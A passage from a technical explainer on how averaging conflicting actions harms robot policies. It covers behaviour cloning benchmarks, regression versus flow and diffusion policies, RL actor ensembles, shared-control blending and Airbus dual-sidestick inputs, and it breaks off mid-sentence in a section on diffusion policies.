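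In the experiments, averaging began at values of β well below the bound. On Circle, success was 90% at β = 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and zero at 0.62 and above. On Sequential, where the bound is 0.365, success fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to 73% at 0.02 and zero at 0.04. ACT, a widely used policy of this design, uses β = 10 by default. The safe range depends on the scale of the loss, so these thresholds don't transfer directly. But for the same bound to allow a two-way choice at β = 10, C would have to be about eight times as large as in Circle. Datres and colleagues conclude that the default probably produces policies with a single mode.

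### How often demonstrations conflict

All the cases above were designed to contain conflict. For ordinary datasets, Datres and colleagues estimate how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain for a given state. They pick a state from one demonstration and find nearly identical states in other demonstrations of the same task, using at most one per demonstration. They fit a smooth joint distribution to those states and the 10 or 30 actions that followed, derive the distribution of actions at the original state, and count the peaks that hold at least 2.5% of the probability. On the four navigation tasks, whose true counts are 2, 4, 16 and 16, the method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

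They then applied it to five simulated benchmarks and to the tissue-grasping data. The figures are averages over about 1,000 states per dataset.

| Dataset | Modes, next 10 actions | Modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

In most states of the simulated benchmarks, then, there is only one good action. This is surprising for Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and for BlockPush, because researchers have used both to test policies that can represent several modes.

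However, an average over states can be low even when demonstrations conflict at the moments that matter. If every state had either one mode or two, a count of 1.14 would mean that 14% of states offered a choice. Once a robot has set off to the left, its later states leave little doubt about what to do next, so a task with one crucial choice may have a count near 1. In the tissue data, for example, the count is 1.47 over the next ten actions, although every attempt involves a two-way choice. Datres and colleagues note that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at branching points.

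The estimates also depend on how close two states must be to count as the same. With a tighter limit, the Kitchen count falls to 1.00, perhaps because too few demonstrations pass that close to each other to reveal a second peak. With a looser limit, the Push-T count for the next 10 actions rises to 1.14. The count never exceeded 1.23 on any simulated benchmark at any of the settings tried.

In BlockPush, a robot has to push two blocks to two targets, in either order. Datres and colleagues' regression policy, which has only one action for each state, completed an average of 1.99 of the 2 pushes, the best score of any policy tested. It also used both orders about equally often. The starting positions varied between trials, and the policy apparently learned to choose the order from them. Variety across a dataset therefore doesn't prove that demonstrations conflict in any one situation, because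 two demonstrators who push the blocks in different orders may have started from different positions.

### Comparing regression with generative policies

If demonstrations seldom conflict, regression should do about as well as generative policies on the same tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 28 benchmarks by comparing regression with flow policies, which are generative policies that turn random noise into an action over several steps. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network, so Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both and fed the regression version zeros in place of the noise. They reported results from the best-performing network for each kind of policy.

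The regression and flow policies had similar success rates on most tasks. Regression's success rate was more than 5% lower on only a few, and those required high precision, such as inserting a part, rather than having an obvious choice of route. There was no substantial gap on Push-T.

Pan and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the trained flow policies directly. For each decision, they drew 64 actions from the policy and executed the mean. They compared this with executing a single random draw and with starting from zero noise, which always gives the same action for a given observation.

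| Action carried out | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| Mean of 64 draws | 95% | 97% | 76% |
| Zero noise | 97% | 99% | 78% |

The mean scored only two to four percentage points below a random draw. If the draws had split evenly between two routes at some crucial point, the mean would have failed nearly every time, as the cloned policy did in the block-pushing test. The small loss could be chance, or it could come from a few attempts in which the policy did have to choose between routes. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* reports that averaging also leaves the performance of large pretrained robot models largely unchanged.

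In another experiment, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the data. They ran a trained flow policy from zero noise and used recordings of its behavior as new demonstrations, so that the same observation always had the same action. On the original human demonstrations, flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58%, compared with 72% and 64% on the new ones. Something other than conflicting demonstrations must account for the 8-point advantage that remained. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 12-point reduction came from removing conflicting choices and how much from removing ordinary human imprecision.

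Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to flow policies computing an action in several supervised steps, with some noise added in training. To test this, they built a policy that keeps those two features but doesn't learn a distribution. It predicts an action, refines it once, and always outputs the same action for the same observation. This policy performed essentially as well as the flow policies.

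### Heavy-tailed errors as a rival explanation

*Residual Modeling* offers a different explanation for the gap. It measured how far the predictions of trained policies are from the demonstrated actions, including on Bridge and Fractal, two datasets recorded with real robots. Very large errors were much more common than a bell curve would predict. Under squared error, each demonstration's influence on the network is proportional to its error, so a small share of the demonstrations dominates training and the network fits the rest less well.

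Their remedy changes the loss and leaves the policy with a single output. The network also predicts how large its error is likely to be in each situation, and the loss follows a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. Let r be the average size of the error relative to the predicted scale. The pull of a demonstration is then proportional to

$$r \cdot \frac{c+1}{c+r^2}$$

where c is a constant that the designer sets. With c = 1, a demonstration with r = 1 has a pull of 1, and one with r = 10 has a pull of only 0.2.

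Diffusion policies, like flow policies, turn noise into an action step by step. On RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, one type of network had a success rate of 81.7% with ordinary regression, 93.8% with diffusion and 95.3% with the new loss. With another type of network, the rates were 82.6%, 94.3% and 91.9%. A policy with a single output closed most or all of the 12-point gap between regression and diffusion, which would be hard to explain if the gap arose because such policies can't represent several modes.

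The two explanations overlap, though. Suppose demonstrators choose between two routes and follow the chosen route exactly. If they split evenly, every demonstration lies one standard deviation from the mean, so there are no heavy tails. If only one in twenty takes the second route, those demonstrations lie 4.4 standard deviations out and look like extreme errors. A loss that discounts extreme errors would then give the rare route little weight and stay close to the common one, while squared error would shift towards the middle. Some of the benefit of the Student-t loss may therefore come from avoiding a mild form of averaging. With an even split, as on a task like the tissue grasp, the new loss would still have to settle on one side or the other.

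### Whether the benchmarks understate the problem

Despite these results, averaging could still be a serious problem that the standard tests miss. Trained policies may have already dropped a mode, in which case the mean of 64 draws would be harmless even if the demonstrations conflicted. The tissue-grasping policy shows that this can happen. It used only one side, so the average of its draws would presumably be another grasp on that side. Pan and colleagues also examined states chosen for their ambiguity. When the robot in Push-T stood on the T-shape's axis of symmetry, where going left or right is equally good, every draw went to the same side. In Kitchen, where a robot arm can begin with any of several subtasks, the draws formed a single cluster. These results could mean that the policies had dropped a mode, or that the demonstrators had mostly made the same choice in those states.

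Datres and colleagues' counts are useful here because they come from the demonstrations, not from a trained policy. The counts are close to 1 for Push-T, so losing a mode there would affect few states. The count reaches 1.23 for Kitchen, so a policy with a single cluster may well have lost something, but with a success rate of 99%, there is no sign that the loss hurt performance.

Conflict may also grow with the length of the predicted sequence, because two routes round an obstacle can begin with the same few movements and differ only later. This would matter because most current policies predict action chunks. The counts for tissue grasping support this idea, rising from 1.47 to 2.27 when the sequence grew from 10 actions to 30. In the simulated benchmarks, the counts rose only slightly in four of the five and fell in Push-T.

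Longer action sequences also did not consistently hurt regression more than the other policies. Datres and colleagues trained policies to predict 10 or 30 actions and had them replan after every two. On Kitchen, the longer sequence lowered the regression policy's score from 3.29 to 3.00 out of 4, a generative policy with a random code from 3.21 to 2.74, and a flow policy from 2.83 to 2.42. On BlockPush, regression lost the most, falling from 1.99 to 1.79 out of 2, but it still had the highest score of the three. The flow policy fell from 1.48 to 1.35, and the policy with a random code rose from 1.65 to 1.72. On Push-T, regression fell far behind when the robot carried out all 30 actions without new observations, scoring 0.33 against 0.62 for flow. But Push-T has the lowest mode count of all the tasks at that length, so conflict between demonstrations is an unlikely cause.

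The benchmarks may also be unrepresentative of the data that robots will learn from. Some could hardly contain much disagreement, since Lei and colleagues note that the demonstrations come from scripted programs in Meta-World and from agents trained by reinforcement learning in two other common benchmarks. A script tends to do the same thing each time, unlike a group of people wiping a table. Generative policies can also outperform regression when demonstrations don't conflict. On Meta-World, where the mode count was about 1.05, Datres and colleagues' regression policy scored 58% and their best generative policy 74%.

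This is the hardest of the three objections to dismiss, but the direct evidence for it comes from tasks that researchers designed to have two equally good answers. Datres and colleagues list large real-robot datasets as still to be examined. Until someone counts the modes in those datasets, a developer can check a new dataset at the points where the task allows different good actions, since an average over all states reveals little about those points. The check is worthwhile because generative policies are slower. In Datres and colleagues' simulated tests, the regression policy averaged about 34 predictions per second and the flow policy about 6.

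## Averaging separate controllers: trained ensembles and shared control

Designers of ensembles choose to average controllers, whereas a cloned policy averages because of its loss function. They usually do this because reinforcement learning is unreliable. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce a good controller and a poor one, and a controller that does well at one checkpoint can do badly at the next. An engineer who deploys a single actor may therefore pick a bad one.

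Januszewski and colleagues ran trained controllers many times on a simulated humanoid that learns to move forward, starting from slightly different positions. The scores of three existing methods varied by as much as 11%, while those of the team's five-actor ensemble stayed within 1% of its average.

With discrete actions, an ensemble can vote, so if three of five actors choose "left", the machine goes left. In *SEERL*, Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2020) recommend majority voting for discrete actions, with ties broken at random. Continuous proposals are almost never identical, so a literal vote fails. In the five-actor example, every steering command gets one vote, although three of the actors plainly agree. Counting near matches requires a tolerance. Saphal and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.005 to 0.01 to check whether a member agreed with its ensemble, but at 0.01 none of the five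 steering commands match.

Matches are even rarer when there are more commands. The simulated humanoid has 17 joint commands, and if two actors had an independent 50% chance of matching on each, they would match on all 17 about once in 131,000 decisions. Duell and Udluft's 2013 rules use groups of nearby proposals instead, but averaging is simpler because it needs neither groups nor a tolerance.

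### What one faulty member does to the mean

Suppose four actors steer at 0.6, the centre of the right-hand gap, and a fifth is faulty and always steers hard left, at −1. The mean of all five actions is 0.28, which has a value of 0.10. Deploying one of the five actors at random gives an expected value of 0.81, with a one-in-five chance of getting the faulty actor and a value of 0.03.

With nineteen good actors and one faulty one, the mean action is 0.52 and its value is 0.87. Picking an actor at random has a higher expected value, 0.95, but selects the faulty actor one time in twenty. Averaging therefore replaces a rare large loss with a small certain one. This works only if there are few faulty actors or their errors are small compared with the width of the gap.

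### Ensembles whose members are trained alike

In Januszewski and colleagues' method, ED2, five actors start from different random weights and learn from the same stored experience, each with its own critics. To gather data, the system picks one actor at random and follows it for a whole episode. It averages the five actors' actions only during evaluation.

Saphal and colleagues get their ensemble from a single training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, repeatedly falls from a high value almost to zero and jumps back up. They save a policy at each low point, and the next jump pushes the network towards a different solution. They select five of the saved policies, favouring those that make few errors and differ from one another.

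The table compares each ensemble with a single-actor method of the same kind, ED2 with SOP and SEERL with SAC. Higher scores are better. Scores are comparable only within each pair because training and testing differed between the two papers.

| Task | SOP | ED2 | SAC | SEERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,350 | 3,512 | 3,379 | 3,156 |
| Walker | 5,458 | 6,222 | 2,112 | 4,366 |
| Ant | 5,507 | 6,862 | 1,958 | 2,564 |
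| Humanoid | 6,456 | 7,307 | 4,380 | 4,845 |

ED2 also beat SOP on six of eight variants in which the reward arrived late or only after the robot had covered some distance. The two exceptions were Ant tasks.

ED2 differs from SOP in more than the averaging, so Januszewski and colleagues ran it again with the same training but evaluated only the first of its five actors. The score fell to about SOP's level and became less stable. Giving SOP a larger network or more training updates didn't bring it up to ED2's level. ED2's gain therefore depends on averaging at evaluation, and also on how the system gathers its data. When one actor gathered all the data and the system still averaged five at evaluation, performance collapsed, possibly because the other four had learned from behaviour unlike their own.

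SEERL's scores are weaker evidence about averaging because Saphal and colleagues list four ways to combine continuous actions, including the mean, but do not state which one produced the scores. They also warn that the mean can fail if one or more proposed actions are far off.

### Ensembles of uneven quality

Oliveira and Caarls (2021) support that warning in *A History-based Framework for Online Continuous Action Ensembles in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they deliberately put bad actors into their ensembles. They tried 32 training configurations, which differed in learning rate, network size and similar choices, and ranked them by how well each did alone. They then built groups of 16 actors, with 12, 8 or 4 from the best configurations and the rest from the worst.

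They compared the plain mean with a rule that repeatedly discards the proposal furthest from the mean and averages the last two. Their method adds a filter based on each actor's history. At every step, it measures how far each proposal lies from the group's centre and updates that actor's running average, giving the new measurement a weight of 1%. It then keeps the quarter of the actors with the best running averages. The table gives scores for actors trained in advance. Higher scores are better, so −793 is better than −1,416.

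| Task | Actors from the best configurations | Plain mean | Mean after history filter | Outliers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 12 of 16 | −1,416 | −793 | −779 |
| Pendulum | 4 of 16 | −4,043 | −2,174 | −2,327 |
| Cart-pole | 12 of 16 | −516 | −268 | −392 |
| Cart-pole | 4 of 16 | −1,637 | −924 | −1,062 |
| Cart with double pole | 12 of 16 | 535 | 603 | 609 |
| Cart with double pole | 4 of 16 | 317 | 479 | 485 |

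The plain mean scored below the outlier rule in all 18 comparisons, including those with the evenly mixed groups and those where the actors learned while the ensemble was in control. The mean did much worse when the actors learned together. On the double pole, with 12 good configurations, it scored 88 against 565 for the outlier rule. A poor average does extra harm during joint learning because it also determines what data the actors learn from. ED2 avoids this by following one actor at a time during training.

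The filter recovers most of what the mean lost, so bad members were probably the main problem. Its score measures agreement with the group, although Oliveira and Caarls describe it as past performance, so an actor that is right when most of the others are wrong gets a bad score. The filter also wouldn't help if good actors split evenly. If four actors propose −0.62, −0.58, 0.55 and 0.65, their mean is 0. The two proposals nearest the mean are −0.58 and 0.55, and their average, −0.015, leads into the obstacle.

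They also tested their best combination, the outlier rule with the filter, on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. It scored 2,057, against 1,419 for the best single configuration. Both scores are low compared with the 5,440 that Saphal and colleagues list for the same base algorithm on this task, although the length of training may have differed. An ensemble of weak actors has more room for improvement, so the 45% gain may not carry over to well-tuned controllers.

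### Whether members trained on one reward reach different modes

ED2's results suggest that its five actors seldom proposed seriously conflicting actions on the standard running tasks. The tasks are probably part of the reason, since a robot can set off on either foot, but once it is moving, its leg positions largely determine which leg has to move next. Shared training is another likely reason. When Januszewski and colleagues trained all five actors against a single critic, performance dropped severely, and they suspect that the actors had become very similar.

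They also built a task in which the humanoid could walk to either of two destinations, so two good actors might head in different directions. Taking the proposed action that the critics scored highest worked better than averaging on this task, but worse on the standard tasks. Conflict between actors heading for different destinations would produce that pattern. But the critics' choice also did better than averaging in a version with one destination, where the actors had less reason to propose different actions. Another possible explanation is that some of the actors never learned to reach the destination at all.

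The pendulum may be another case. If it starts hanging down, it can swing up in either direction, and averaging two actors that push in opposite directions cancels their actions. The mean fell much further behind there than on the double pole, which starts near its balanced position. But those ensembles all contained bad actors, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the loss came from cancellation.

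Saphal and colleagues found that independently trained policies differed much more, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, than policies saved from one run, and they attribute the poor scores of independent ensembles to this difference. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.01, it is 50 for actors centred on 0.55 and 0.65, and 7,200 for actors centred on −0.6 and 0.6. Both pairs hardly overlap, but only the second has an obstacle between its centres. A large divergence therefore doesn't show that the members chose different modes.

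### Blending a person's command with a machine's

In shared control, one of the actors is a person, whom the designer can't retrain to agree with the others. Linear blending combines the person's command u_h with the robot's command u_R:

$$u = K_h u_h + K_R u_R, \qquad K_h + K_R = 1$$

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, an earlier paper by Dragan and Srinivasa, splits assistance into predicting what the person is trying to do and arbitrating between the robot's command and the person's. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested with users what counts as good arbitration, and concluded that the weights on the two commands should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

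Good weights are hard to find when the two commands steer around opposite sides of an obstacle. If the person steers at −0.6 and the robot at 0.6, every robot weight between about 0.15 and 0.85 gives a command worth less than half as much as either proposal. One solution is to give one party full control, which *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* treats as a special case of blending. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* uses a smoother version, in which the robot's weight falls as the distance between the two target positions grows. This leaves the person in charge when the two disagree strongly, but the robot also stops helping.

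### Trautman's obstacle case

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, works out when a linear blend is the right answer. Let the robot's belief about the best path be a bell curve with centre m and variance v. Let h be the person's path, and let the agreement between h and a candidate path f be exp(−(f − h)²/2γ), where a smaller γ ties the robot more closely to the person. Multiplying the bell curve by the agreement term gives another bell curve, which peaks at

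$$f = \frac{v}{v+\gamma}\,h + \frac{\gamma}{v+\gamma}\,m$$

This is a linear blend whose weights follow from the two variances. The derivation holds only if the robot's belief and the person's each have a single peak.

A field of obstacles usually leaves several safe paths. In Trautman's example, the robot has two, and the person is following a safe path close to the robot's second-best. Linear blending combines the person's path with only the robot's best one. If the two weights are similar, the blended path runs between the two safe ones and is unsafe. If the robot's weight is much larger, it overrides a person who was already safe, and if the person's weight is much larger, the robot provides effectively no assistance.

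His alternative keeps every safe path in play. The system holds one probability distribution over the robot's paths and another over the paths the person may intend. It multiplies both by the agreement term and carries out the robot's part of the most probable combination. In the steering example, suppose the robot gives probability 0.7 to the right-hand gap and 0.3 to the left-hand one, with a variance of 0.0025 around each. The person steers at −0.5, and γ is 0.1. Each gap's weight is then its probability multiplied by

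$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-m)^2}{2(\gamma+v)}\right)$$

The result is 0.286 for the left-hand gap, about 150 times the 0.0019 for the right-hand gap, so the command is −0.598, almost exactly the centre of the left-hand gap. An equal linear blend of −0.5 and the robot's preferred 0.6 gives 0.05, which has a value of about 0.001.

If the person steers towards the obstacle, the method still moves the command to one of the gaps, without a separate rule for overriding bad input. With these numbers, the choice switches from left to right when the person's command rises past −0.07. The command has to jump somewhere if it is never to point at the obstacle, but because the robot prefers the right, someone who steers very slightly left ends up going right.

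Trautman proves that linear blending is suboptimal if either distribution has several peaks, but he accepts that it is fine when the person's most likely path and the robot's best path are close together. The theorem's measure of a path is the same joint probability that his own method maximises, so it doesn't show that people would steer better with his system, and he ran no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that others have since applied the framework to wheelchair navigation, and also warns that a planner with a single path to the most likely goal risks conflict with the user.

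### Filtering the blend afterwards

The BarrierIK system keeps linear blending and corrects the result with a solver, which looks for joint angles that follow the blended target while satisfying a control barrier condition. Ten people tested it in virtual reality by steering a simulated arm to put three cubes in a basket among obstacles. Each person made five attempts with each of six systems: three solvers, with and without the robot's assistance.

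With the two solvers that lacked the barrier condition, blended assistance led to more collisions than no assistance. The barrier condition reduced collisions among the assisted systems, but the barrier solver with no assistance had the fewest. The researchers do not claim that these differences are statistically significant. Most systems succeeded about 80% of the time, and participants' preferences were split between no help at all and assistance with the barrier.

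The study fits Trautman's warning that blending can make safe commands unsafe. It doesn't show how often that happened, because the researchers counted collisions without recording whether both commands had been safe before blending. A filter can't restore the choice of route lost in blending, so the arm may deadlock in front of an obstacle.

### Two pilots and two sidesticks

Airbus airliners with sidesticks have an averaging problem when both pilots move their sticks at once. The sticks are not mechanically linked, and the aircraft adds the two signals. The sum has the same direction as the mean but is twice as large.

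Pilots can do this without meaning to. The ATSB's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026), a summary by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes a Jetstar crew who made an inadvertent dual input while breaking off a landing in turbulence at Sydney in June 2025.

The pilots of AirAsia flight 8501, an A320 that crashed in 2014, gave opposing inputs. According to the aviation website Fighter Sweep, the first officer pulled his stick all the way back while the captain pushed his slightly forward. The aircraft was stalling and needed its nose lowered to recover, but the combined command was still nose-up. If the captain had pushed his stick a fifth of full travel, for example, the sum would have been four fifths of a full nose-up command.

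According to the website, the captain could have recovered the aircraft by holding down a takeover button, which locks out the other stick after 40 seconds. This is the website's own judgement, not a finding by the official investigators about the cause. One pilot's input was right and the other's was wrong, as with the faulty actor that steers hard left, so this was not a conflict between two good ways out of the stall. When the inputs were added, the larger, wrong input outweighed the right one.

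Opposing pilot inputs can also be dangerous on aircraft with mechanically linked controls, which have no sidestick signals to add. *Dual inputs an underestimated phenomenon on aeroplanes with conventional flight controls*, by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, describes an ATR 72 that met windshear while descending towards Sydney in February 2014. The co-pilot raised the nose to slow down. The captain, worried about the speed, took hold of the controls without saying so, and the co-pilot, unaware of this, pushed the other way. This triggered a mechanism that uncouples the two pilots' pitch controls. The BEA attributes the resulting manoeuvre, which exceeded the aircraft's load limit and caused substantial damage, to the opposing inputs.

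## Sampling one proposal instead of averaging

A machine that carries out one actor's proposal unchanged can't produce a compromise action. The simplest way to do this is to pick an actor at random and follow its proposal, a rule voting theorists call random dictatorship. In the five-actor example, this has an average value of about 0.975, compared with 0.006 for the mean action.

The rule is risky when some of the actors are bad. If one of N actors is faulty, it takes control with probability 1/N. If an engineer draws one of five actors at random for each of ten runs, one faulty actor controls at least one run with probability 89%.

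Drawing one proposal also doesn't cancel the actors' errors as averaging does, and that cancelling raised the expected value from 0.83 to 0.96 in the single-gap example. Averaging is therefore better suited to actors that aim at the same action and miss it slightly, and drawing to actors that choose different good actions. The designer also has to decide how long the machine follows each drawn proposal, because redrawing at every step can make it alternate between left and right.

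### Adding distributions and multiplying them

Drawing an actor at random adds the actors' distributions together, with equal weights. One could also multiply them, which favours actions that every actor considers probable. That sounds like a sensible form of agreement, but it brings the compromise back when each actor has a single peak. Take two bell curves of equal width σ, centred on −0.6 and +0.6. Their product is proportional to

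$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a+0.6)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(a-0.6)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\cdot\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.36}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first factor on the right-hand side is a bell curve centred on 0, which steers straight at the obstacle, and it is narrower than either original. The product of five equally wide curves centred on the five steering proposals has its centre at 0.12, their plain mean, and is √5 times narrower than each of them. If two curves differ in width, the centre of their product moves towards the narrower one. With a width of 0.05 for the left curve and 0.1 for the right, the centre is at −0.36, which has a value of 0.28.

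The second factor doesn't depend on a, so rescaling the product to make the probabilities add up to one removes it. But a tiny value is a sign that the proposals are far apart relative to σ. For σ = 0.05 the factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³, compared with 0.37 for proposals of 0.55 and 0.65. A designer who multiplies policies can check its size before rescaling and refuse to act on the product if the factor is tiny.

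Multiplying the actors' distributions works much better when each actor keeps several peaks. Suppose one actor gives probability one half to each gap, and a second gives one half to the right-hand gap and, by mistake, one half to going straight. All the peaks have width 0.05. The product puts practically all its probability on the right-hand gap, because only that peak appears in both distributions. The mixture would steer at the obstacle a quarter of the time. But if the first actor had kept only its left-hand peak, the two would have no peak in common, and the product would peak at −0.3, about halfway between the left-hand gap and the second actor's mistaken peak.

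The same arithmetic governs diffusion policies. A diffusion policy doesn't give its probability distribution directly. It learns the score, the slope of the logarithm of the distribution, which points towards more probable actions. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a designer who adds the scores of two diffusion policies is in effect multiplying them. For two bell curves of width s centred on −0.6 and +0.6, the sum is

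$$-\frac{a+0.6}{s^2}-\frac{a-0.6}{s^2}=-\frac{2a}{s^2}$$

which points towards 0 from either side. Noise only makes s larger, so this holds at every step of the sampling and the procedure ends near 0. (When the policies have several peaks, the sum matches the product exactly only once the noise has gone, so the result is approximate.)

The score of a mixture is also a sum of the separate scores, but each is weighted by that actor's share of the total probability density at a. Near +0.6 the right-hand actor has nearly all the weight, so the score points towards +0.6. Calculating the weights requires the densities, which aren't readily available from diffusion policies. Choosing one policy at random and running it as usual samples from the same mixture without calculating densities.

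### How one network can hold several peaks

A single policy trained on conflicting demonstrations needs a network whose output distribution can have more than one peak. Making the output random is not enough. If half the demonstrators steer at exactly −0.6 and half at +0.6, the best-fitting bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. Only about 29% of draws from it have a value above one half.

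A Gaussian mixture, as in Bishop's mixture density networks, is the most direct extension. The machine picks one of the network's bell curves at random, with probabilities given by their weights, and then draws an action from that curve. The Behavior Transformer gets a similar result by grouping the demonstrated actions into clusters. For each situation, the network predicts a probability for every cluster and a small offset from the cluster's centre. For the five steering commands, two clusters would have centres at −0.60 and 0.60, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and offsets of a few hundredths. The designer has to choose the number of clusters. With only one, the method would reduce to regression, and its best answer would be 0.12.

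*Categorical Policies* (Islam and Huber, 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The policy draws a discrete code, then draws an action from a bell curve that depends on the code. Training needs a gradient, which a random choice among codes lacks, so Islam and Huber tried two workarounds. The first treats the choice, during learning only, as if it passed the probabilities through unchanged. The second replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. On six simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, both versions matched or beat a policy with a single bell curve, and the first did better than the second. Islam and Huber credit wider exploration during training. However, the codes are not routes as in the obstacle example. The bell curve depends only on the code and not on the situation, so the codes also have to encode fine differences in angle, and good scores don't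 show that the policy could still choose between two distinct actions in any situation.

Implicit Behavioral Cloning trains a network that takes a situation and an action and returns a number, called the energy, which training makes low for demonstrated actions. At run time, a search looks for an action with low energy. In the obstacle example, the energy would have two valleys, at −0.6 and +0.6. As the vehicle moves from the left of the centre line to the right, the depths of the valleys can change smoothly while the lowest point jumps from −0.6 to +0.6, skipping the commands between them. A continuous network can therefore produce a discontinuous rule, which a continuous policy that outputs the action directly can't. The method is slower because it runs a search for every decision.

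Flow policies move random noise ε to an action m in several steps. Training draws a straight line from the noise to the action, m_t = (1 − t)ε + tm, and teaches the network the average direction of travel at each point of each line. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that one full step from noise gives the mean of the demonstrated actions. At t = 0 the network's input is only noise, which carries no information about m, so the average direction is E[m] − ε, and adding it to ε gives E[m]. A flow policy that takes one full step from noise is therefore a regression policy, and in the obstacle example it steers into the obstacle.

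Later steps separate the routes. If the demonstrated actions are −0.6 and +0.6, equally often, the best estimate of the final action for a point x at time t is

$$E[m \mid m_t = x] = 0.6\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{0.6\,t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

For x = 0.3 this estimate is 0 at the start, 0.21 halfway and 0.60 at t = 0.8. By symmetry, every positive starting value ends at +0.6 and every negative one at −0.6. The estimate averages the two actions early on and settles on one of them later, so taking fewer steps to save time risks producing an action between them.

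On ordinary tasks the risk seems small. Saied and colleagues ran two large pretrained flow policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on 50 simulated household tasks. Using one step instead of the usual five lowered Xiaomi's success rate from 58.2% to 55.8%, and using one step instead of four lowered GR00T's from 23.1% to 19.3%. GR00T's largest drop, from 15.4% to 8.1%, was on multi-step activities it had seen in training. Some of that may come from averaging across choices, but taking one step also removes random variation in the robot's movements, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

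### Smooth samplers and the space between the peaks

The ideal flow policy for two exact routes jumps at zero noise, because starting values just above and just below zero lead to opposite sides. A trained network can be steep there but can't jump. Let L be the most that the action can change per unit change in the noise (its Lipschitz constant). The commands worth at least one half lie in two intervals 0.84 apart, so noise values that lead to different intervals must differ by at least 0.84/L. The noise between them leads to actions between the intervals. If the two sides are equally likely, at least 17% of draws land in between when L is 2, at least 3.4% when L is 10, and at least 0.3% when L is 100.

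Giving the network more noise inputs doesn't get around this. Datres and colleagues use a theorem about bell-shaped distributions to prove a limit that holds for any number of inputs. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes, and let N be the number of modes that each receive more than a probability τ. Then

$$N \le 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|z_\tau|+1\right)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta} \right\rfloor$$

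where z_τ is the value that a standard bell curve falls below with probability τ, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A smoother sampler can represent fewer modes that lie far apart. The limit is loose, however. With τ = 1%, the factor in front of L/Δ is about 545, so sixteen modes need an L/Δ of only 0.03. A corollary is more informative, because it counts the probability B that falls outside every mode:

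$$L \cdot B \ge (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi(z_\tau)$$

Here φ is the standard normal density. For a given number of modes, the sampler must either be steep or produce many invalid actions.

Datres and colleagues measured both quantities for a flow policy on their four navigation tasks. They drew 4,096 noise inputs for each task and estimated steepness from how abruptly the path changed between inputs that led to different routes.

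| Task | Routes | Steepness, L/Δ | Draws outside every route | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 52.6% | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 58.5% | 0.41 |

They also moved in a straight line from one noise input to another and checked the path each point produced. The path was invalid for 46% of the points in Radial and 55% in Corridor, but for hardly any in the other two tasks. These percentages don't measure how often the policy's own draws are invalid, because the policy almost never starts from the middle of the line. Each noise input has 120 numbers, and the midpoint of two such inputs is a much shorter vector than a typical input.

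The pattern fits the theory, and a diffusion policy gave nearly the same figures. But steepness explains only part of the failures. With the measured values and τ = 1%, the corollary implies that at least 8% of draws must be invalid in Radial and 11% in Corridor, far below the 53% and 59% observed. The two low-steepness tasks are also the two with sixteen routes, so these four tasks can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of having many routes to learn. Engineers should still be careful with training methods that keep L low for stability, because Datres and colleagues' results mean that such methods either drop modes or widen the region between them.

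Policies that draw a random code can also produce invalid actions when the codes drawn at run time differ from those in training, because the network then has to decode inputs it has never seen. In Circle, Datres and colleagues got 97% success with a penalty strength of 0.01 but only 77% with 0.001, which was too weak to keep the two kinds of code alike. Averaged over the four tasks, a version that compared the codes only as a whole batch gave valid paths 72% of the time with codes from demonstrations and 57% with codes drawn at random. The penalty therefore has to be weak enough to keep the policy from averaging but strong enough for the drawn codes to produce valid actions.

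### Diffusion policies that drop a route

A policy that can represent several peaks may still learn only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this with Push-T. They started the T-shaped block half a turn away from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They put each demonstration and its mirror image in the same training batch, so the two directions were exactly balanced. They trained ten diffusion policies from different random initializations and ran each 50 times.

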